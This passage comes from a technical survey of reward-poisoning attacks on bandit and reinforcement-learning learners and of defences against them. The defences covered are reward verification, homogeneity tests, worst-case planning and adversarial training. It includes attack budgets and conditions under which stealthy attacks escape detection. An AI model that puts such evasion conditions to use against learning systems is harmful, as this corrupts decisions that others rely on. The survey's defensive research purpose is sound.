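REW ≥ (1 − ε) · OPT − o(T),

where REW is the sum of the true means of the arms the learner pulls and OPT is T times the best arm's mean. Some constant loss is unavoidable, because for every algorithm there is an attack of cost o(T) that keeps the learner's share below 1 by a fixed amount. But the learner can choose an algorithm that makes this amount as small as it likes.

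In the smoothed response, the learner pulls each arm other than the current leader with probability ρ = ε/K, and the leader otherwise. If the best arm's true mean exceeds another arm's by Δ, an attacker with total budget C can hide this gap for about C/(ρΔ) rounds. After that, the true rewards from exploratory pulls outweigh the false ones.

Zuo simulated this with two arms that give a reward of 1 in 50% and 20% of pulls, respectively. The attacker could turn up to 1,000 of the better arm's successes into failures over 100,000 rounds. With ρ = 0.1, the formula predicts that the attack lasts about 33,000 rounds, after which the learner keeps losing 6% of the best possible reward to exploration. With ρ = 0.01, the permanent loss falls to 0.6%, but the attack would last 333,000 rounds, longer than the whole simulation. Zuo also found that learners that explored more found the better arm sooner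 and then wasted more pulls. The o(T) term in the guarantee can therefore include the losses from a long period in which the attacker is in control.

Zuo also proposes a quantal response, named after a model of imperfect human choice. The learner pulls each arm with probability proportional to exp(λ·μ̂ₐ/μ̂*), where μ̂ₐ is the arm's recorded average and μ̂* is the highest recorded average. With λ = 10, the learner pulls the leading arm about 148 times as often as an arm with half its average, and about 22,000 times as often as an arm with an average of zero. The learner wastes fewer pulls on bad arms, but if an attacker reports zero rewards for the best arm, the learner also tests that arm far less often. The asymptotic guarantee is the same as for the smoothed response.

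### Buying true rewards

A learner doesn't have to accept these losses if it can obtain some rewards that the attacker has not touched. Rangi and colleagues let the learner pay for verification, through a secure channel or an audit. Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC (for "explore then commit"), has three steps:

1. The learner tries the arms and verifies every reward.
2. It continues until it can name the best arm with an error probability of at most 1/T.
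3. It pulls that arm in all the remaining rounds and ignores the rewards.

The attacker can alter every reward in the third step without any effect. The expected number of checks is at most of order Σ log T/Δᵢ² and the expected regret at most of order Σ log T/Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is the amount by which arm i falls short of the best arm. This regret bound is the usual one for a good bandit algorithm without an attacker, and it holds however much the attacker changes the rewards.

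The number of checks needed depends heavily on how similar the arms are. Suppose two articles have click rates of 60% and 50%, and the learner knows these rates but not which article has which. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,400 checks of each article are enough for a million rounds, and they lose about 140 clicks. If the rates were 51% and 50%, the same bound would require about 138,000 checks of each article, or more than a quarter of all rounds.

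Rangi and colleagues prove that order log T checks are both sufficient and necessary to restore the original regret. If the number of checks grows only like (log T)^(1−α) for some α between 0 and 1, some attack pushes the regret above order log T.

Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring until the last round. Rangi and colleagues therefore offer Secure-UCB, which spreads the checks over the whole run and has the same guarantees up to constants. Secure-ETC also relies on the reward distributions staying fixed. For example, a news site that had committed to one article would not notice if readers lost interest in it.

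Regret can be higher when the learner can make only B checks and the attacker has no budget limit. Every learner then has regret of at least order T·√(K/B) on some problem. The sum of the regret and the number of checks is at least of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants. This is consistent with the logarithmic result because that result fixes the arms and lets T grow, whereas the bound for limited checks allows a different problem for each T, with arms too similar for B checks to distinguish.

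If the attacker's budget is also limited, a few checks can limit the damage. Secure-BARBAR verifies the first B/K pulls of each arm and uses their average as an anchor. If a later average that includes unverified rewards falls outside a band around the anchor, the learner moves it back to the edge of the band. With 10,000 checks per arm and a 5% chance of error, the band extends 0.014 plus a sixteenth of the arm's currently estimated shortfall on either side of the anchor. Ignoring logarithms and factors of K, the regret from the attack is at most the smaller of C and T/√B. This method covers only weak attackers. Rangi and colleagues outline a similar one for strong attackers when the learner knows C, but leave the case of unknown C open.

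### Testing for altered rewards

A learner that cannot see the true rewards can still check its own records for signs of an attack. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) uses a test of homogeneity, which checks whether all the rewards from an arm could have come from one distribution.

After every pull, the learner computes an interval that extends β(N) on either side of the arm's recorded average, where β is the same allowance for sampling error that ACE uses. Without an attack, all these intervals contain the arm's true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner raises an alarm as soon as the intervals for some arm have no point in common. The chance of a false alarm over the whole run is therefore at most δ, and the test does not affect regret until there is an alarm.

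In the earlier three-arm example (means of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, σ = 0.1), β(1) is about 0.325 when δ = 0.05. If the learner pulls arm 1 first and records a reward of 0.9, the first interval runs from 0.575 to 1.225. The attacker then can't keep arm 1's average below 0.575 in the long run without triggering an alarm, so arm 1 still looks better than the target, whose mean is 0.5. The attacker would have to raise the target's rewards instead, by a total amount proportional to T.

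Wang and colleagues prove this in general for UCB. Let D be the amount by which the first recorded reward exceeds the target's mean plus β(1). If D is positive, then with probability at least 1 − 1/T³ an undetected attack wins the target at most

max{3C/D, 81σ² log T/D², (π²K/3δ)^(2/5)}

pulls. Here D is 0.075. In the worked example for the oracle attack, a total change of about 87 won the target nearly all of a million pulls. With the test in place and this first reward, an attacker with the same budget would get at most about 3,500 pulls without raising an alarm.

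The first reward is random, so whether the condition holds depends on the gap and the noise. With three arms and δ = 0.05, β(1) is 3.25σ. The gap between the first arm and the target must exceed about 5.7σ for the theory to guarantee a 95% chance of catching an attack that almost always succeeds. In the example the gap is 4σ, and the first reward is high enough to meet the condition in about 77% of runs. For clicks, with σ = 1/2, β(1) is 1.63. A click's reward can exceed the target's mean by at most 1, so the condition never holds and the theorem does not guarantee detection on a news site.

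Wang and colleagues prove that an attack can succeed with high probability and remain undetected when the first recorded reward is too low to meet the theorem's condition. They assume that no one controls this reward. More broadly, the test can't detect a distortion that was present from the start, because it compares an arm's rewards only with one another.

Epsilon-greedy has a similar boundary, but not every bandit algorithm does. Wang and colleagues construct a randomised learner that an attacker can steer almost every time without triggering the test. They obtain a version of the boundary only for algorithms that choose arms with limited randomness.

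They also leave open what a learner should do after an alarm. It could discard its records and start again, but the attacker would still be there. An alarm would be more useful to a learner that can then verify some rewards.

### Planning for the worst case

A planning agent receives a complete description of its environment and has no sequence of rewards to test. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) protect such an agent by assuming that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible, measured here by Euclidean distance, to make the target policy outperform all others by a margin ε. Rakhsha and colleagues posed this attack problem.

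The learner sees only the altered rewards, but it can recover a lot from them. The target is the policy that now looks best. The neighbours that the attacker had to push down are the ones that trail it by exactly ε. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the true rewards R must then have the form

R = R̂ + Σ α(s, a) · (ψ_neighbour − ψ_target), with every α(s, a) ≥ 0.

R̂ contains the altered rewards, and the sum runs over the neighbours at the exact margin. For each policy, the vector ψ lists the share of time the policy spends on each state and action, with later steps discounted. The learner knows everything on the right-hand side except the α values, which could be arbitrarily large.

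The learner therefore looks for the policy with the best worst case over all possible α values. If a policy's ψ has a negative inner product with one of the differences, a large α would make its true score arbitrarily bad, so the learner rules out all such policies. From the rest, it picks the one with the highest score under the altered rewards, which only requires solving a linear program. This policy scores at least as high under the true rewards as under the altered ones, so the learner can calculate a minimum for its true score without knowing the true rewards.

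The two-room robot makes this concrete, with average reward per step in place of discounted scores. The attacker again wants it always to head for the corridor. With a margin of 0.1, the optimal attack produces these rewards:

| | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| In workshop, head for workshop | 1 | 0.45 |
| In workshop, head for corridor | 1 | 1.06 |
| In corridor, head for workshop | 0 | −0.06 |
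| In corridor, head for corridor | 0 | 0.55 |

Under the altered rewards, the target policy appears to earn 0.6 per step and each of its two neighbours 0.5. In the linear program's solution, the robot chooses between the two rooms with equal probability, which earns 0.5 under both the altered and the true rewards. Under the true rewards, the target policy earns 0.1 and the best policy 0.9, so the defence recovers half of the loss.

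Banihashem and colleagues report a similar result for the four-state chain of Rakhsha and colleagues. Under the true rewards, the best policy scores 0.34, the target −0.42 and the defence 0.03. (Their caption swaps the target's true and altered scores, but only this reading fits the improvement they describe.)

They also bound the learner's loss relative to the loss from adopting the target policy. When actions do not affect the next state, the defence roughly halves the loss, if it gives up little under the altered rewards. The bound weakens as actions affect the next state more. It also requires a condition on how the defence policy overlaps with the neighbours. Where that condition fails, there are true rewards for which the defence does arbitrarily worse than the target policy. The defence's minimum score still holds in those cases, whereas the target policy has no such minimum.

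In practice the learner won't know the attacker's margin and has to assume an upper limit for it. The result depends on whether that limit is high enough:

- If the limit is at least the true margin and the rewards are poisoned, the learner can read off the exact margin from the smallest lead over any neighbour. The defence is then as good as if the learner had known the margin.
- If the limit is too low, the learner concludes that nobody has tampered with the rewards and adopts the target policy. A limit of 0.05 would leave the robot heading for the corridor.
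- If nobody has tampered with the rewards, a high limit can make the learner abandon the best policy for no reason. Had the robot's altered rewards been genuine, it would have earned 0.5 instead of 0.6.

An attacker can defeat the defence by choosing a margin above the learner's limit, but a larger margin requires larger changes to the rewards. Banihashem and colleagues leave the interaction between the attacker's choice of margin and the learner's choice of limit to future work.

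The assumption that the attack is exactly optimal is more fragile. The learner finds the affected neighbours by looking for leads that agree to within 0.0001. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the rewards after the attack, the learner missed some of these neighbours and the defence performed worse, though it still beat the target policy. Widening the tolerance to 0.1 helped with noisy rewards but could lower the score without noise. The method also needs the transition probabilities and a table of all states and actions, so it doesn't yet apply to deep reinforcement learning.

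### Training against simulated attackers

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* describes a defence that is learned in training rather than derived from a theorem. The learner is a small transformer that takes a record of past actions and rewards and predicts the best action. Its weights stay fixed on a new task, so it can learn only from that record. It trains on 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to lower its true reward while it learns to predict the best action from poisoned records.

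The main test used bandits with five arms, means drawn at random between 0 and 1, noise of 0.3 and 500 rounds. The attacker could add a fixed amount to each arm's reward, but only in a random 40% of rounds. Its budget of 3 applied to the root of the summed squares of the five amounts, which is enough to shift every arm by 1.3. This budget limits the size of the changes and not their total over time, so it isn't comparable with C. For scale, picking arms at random would give a regret of about 167. The average regrets over ten repetitions were:

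| Learner | Attackers trained against this type of learner | Random changes | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with adversarial training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Transformer without it | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB, which discards extreme rewards | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

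The adversarially trained learner also did well against attackers trained on the other five learners, with regrets between 23.8 and 29.8. But it had the highest regret of the six under random changes, which should be easier to handle. This suggests that adversarial training taught it to undo the kind of change that trained attackers make, but helps little against other kinds.

Changing the type of attacker did more damage. The learner in the table trained against attackers that add the same amounts throughout. A learner trained in the same way for longer had a regret of 22.8 against such attackers, but 88.1 against adaptive ones. Robust UCB had a regret of 85.1 against the same adaptive attackers, so training no longer gave an advantage. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the regret against them to 37.1, but raised the regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

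Even the strong results come from a fairly easy test. The researchers tested the learner on attackers from a training run with a different random seed, so that it would not have encountered them before. Those attackers had therefore trained against a different copy of the learner from the one used in the test. A harder test would freeze the trained learner and train a new attacker against it.

The experiment was also a poor test of the robust baselines. Robust Thompson sampling needs an estimate of C, the total change to the rewards, which was about 120 here. With that value it did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling, so the researchers tuned the estimate to 0.5. A guarantee that grows in proportion to C is weak when C is 120 and there are only 500 rounds.

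The gains varied across other tasks. In linear bandits with ten arms, the adversarially trained transformer had a regret of 2.5 under attack, compared with about 35 for both LinUCB and a robust version of it. In a grid world with two prizes, the transformer collected a reward of 242 per episode against its own attackers, while natural policy gradient, a standard undefended method, collected 229 against its own. Natural policy gradient also needed 100 episodes of practice on each new grid, while the transformer needed none. Without an attack, adversarial training lowered the transformer's reward in the grid world from 307 to 267.

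Adversarial training also requires knowing the best action for every practice task. Replacing 30% of these actions with the second-best arm raised regret in the main test from 24.2 to 41.2. The method therefore suits developers who can simulate many tasks like the real one and solve them in advance.
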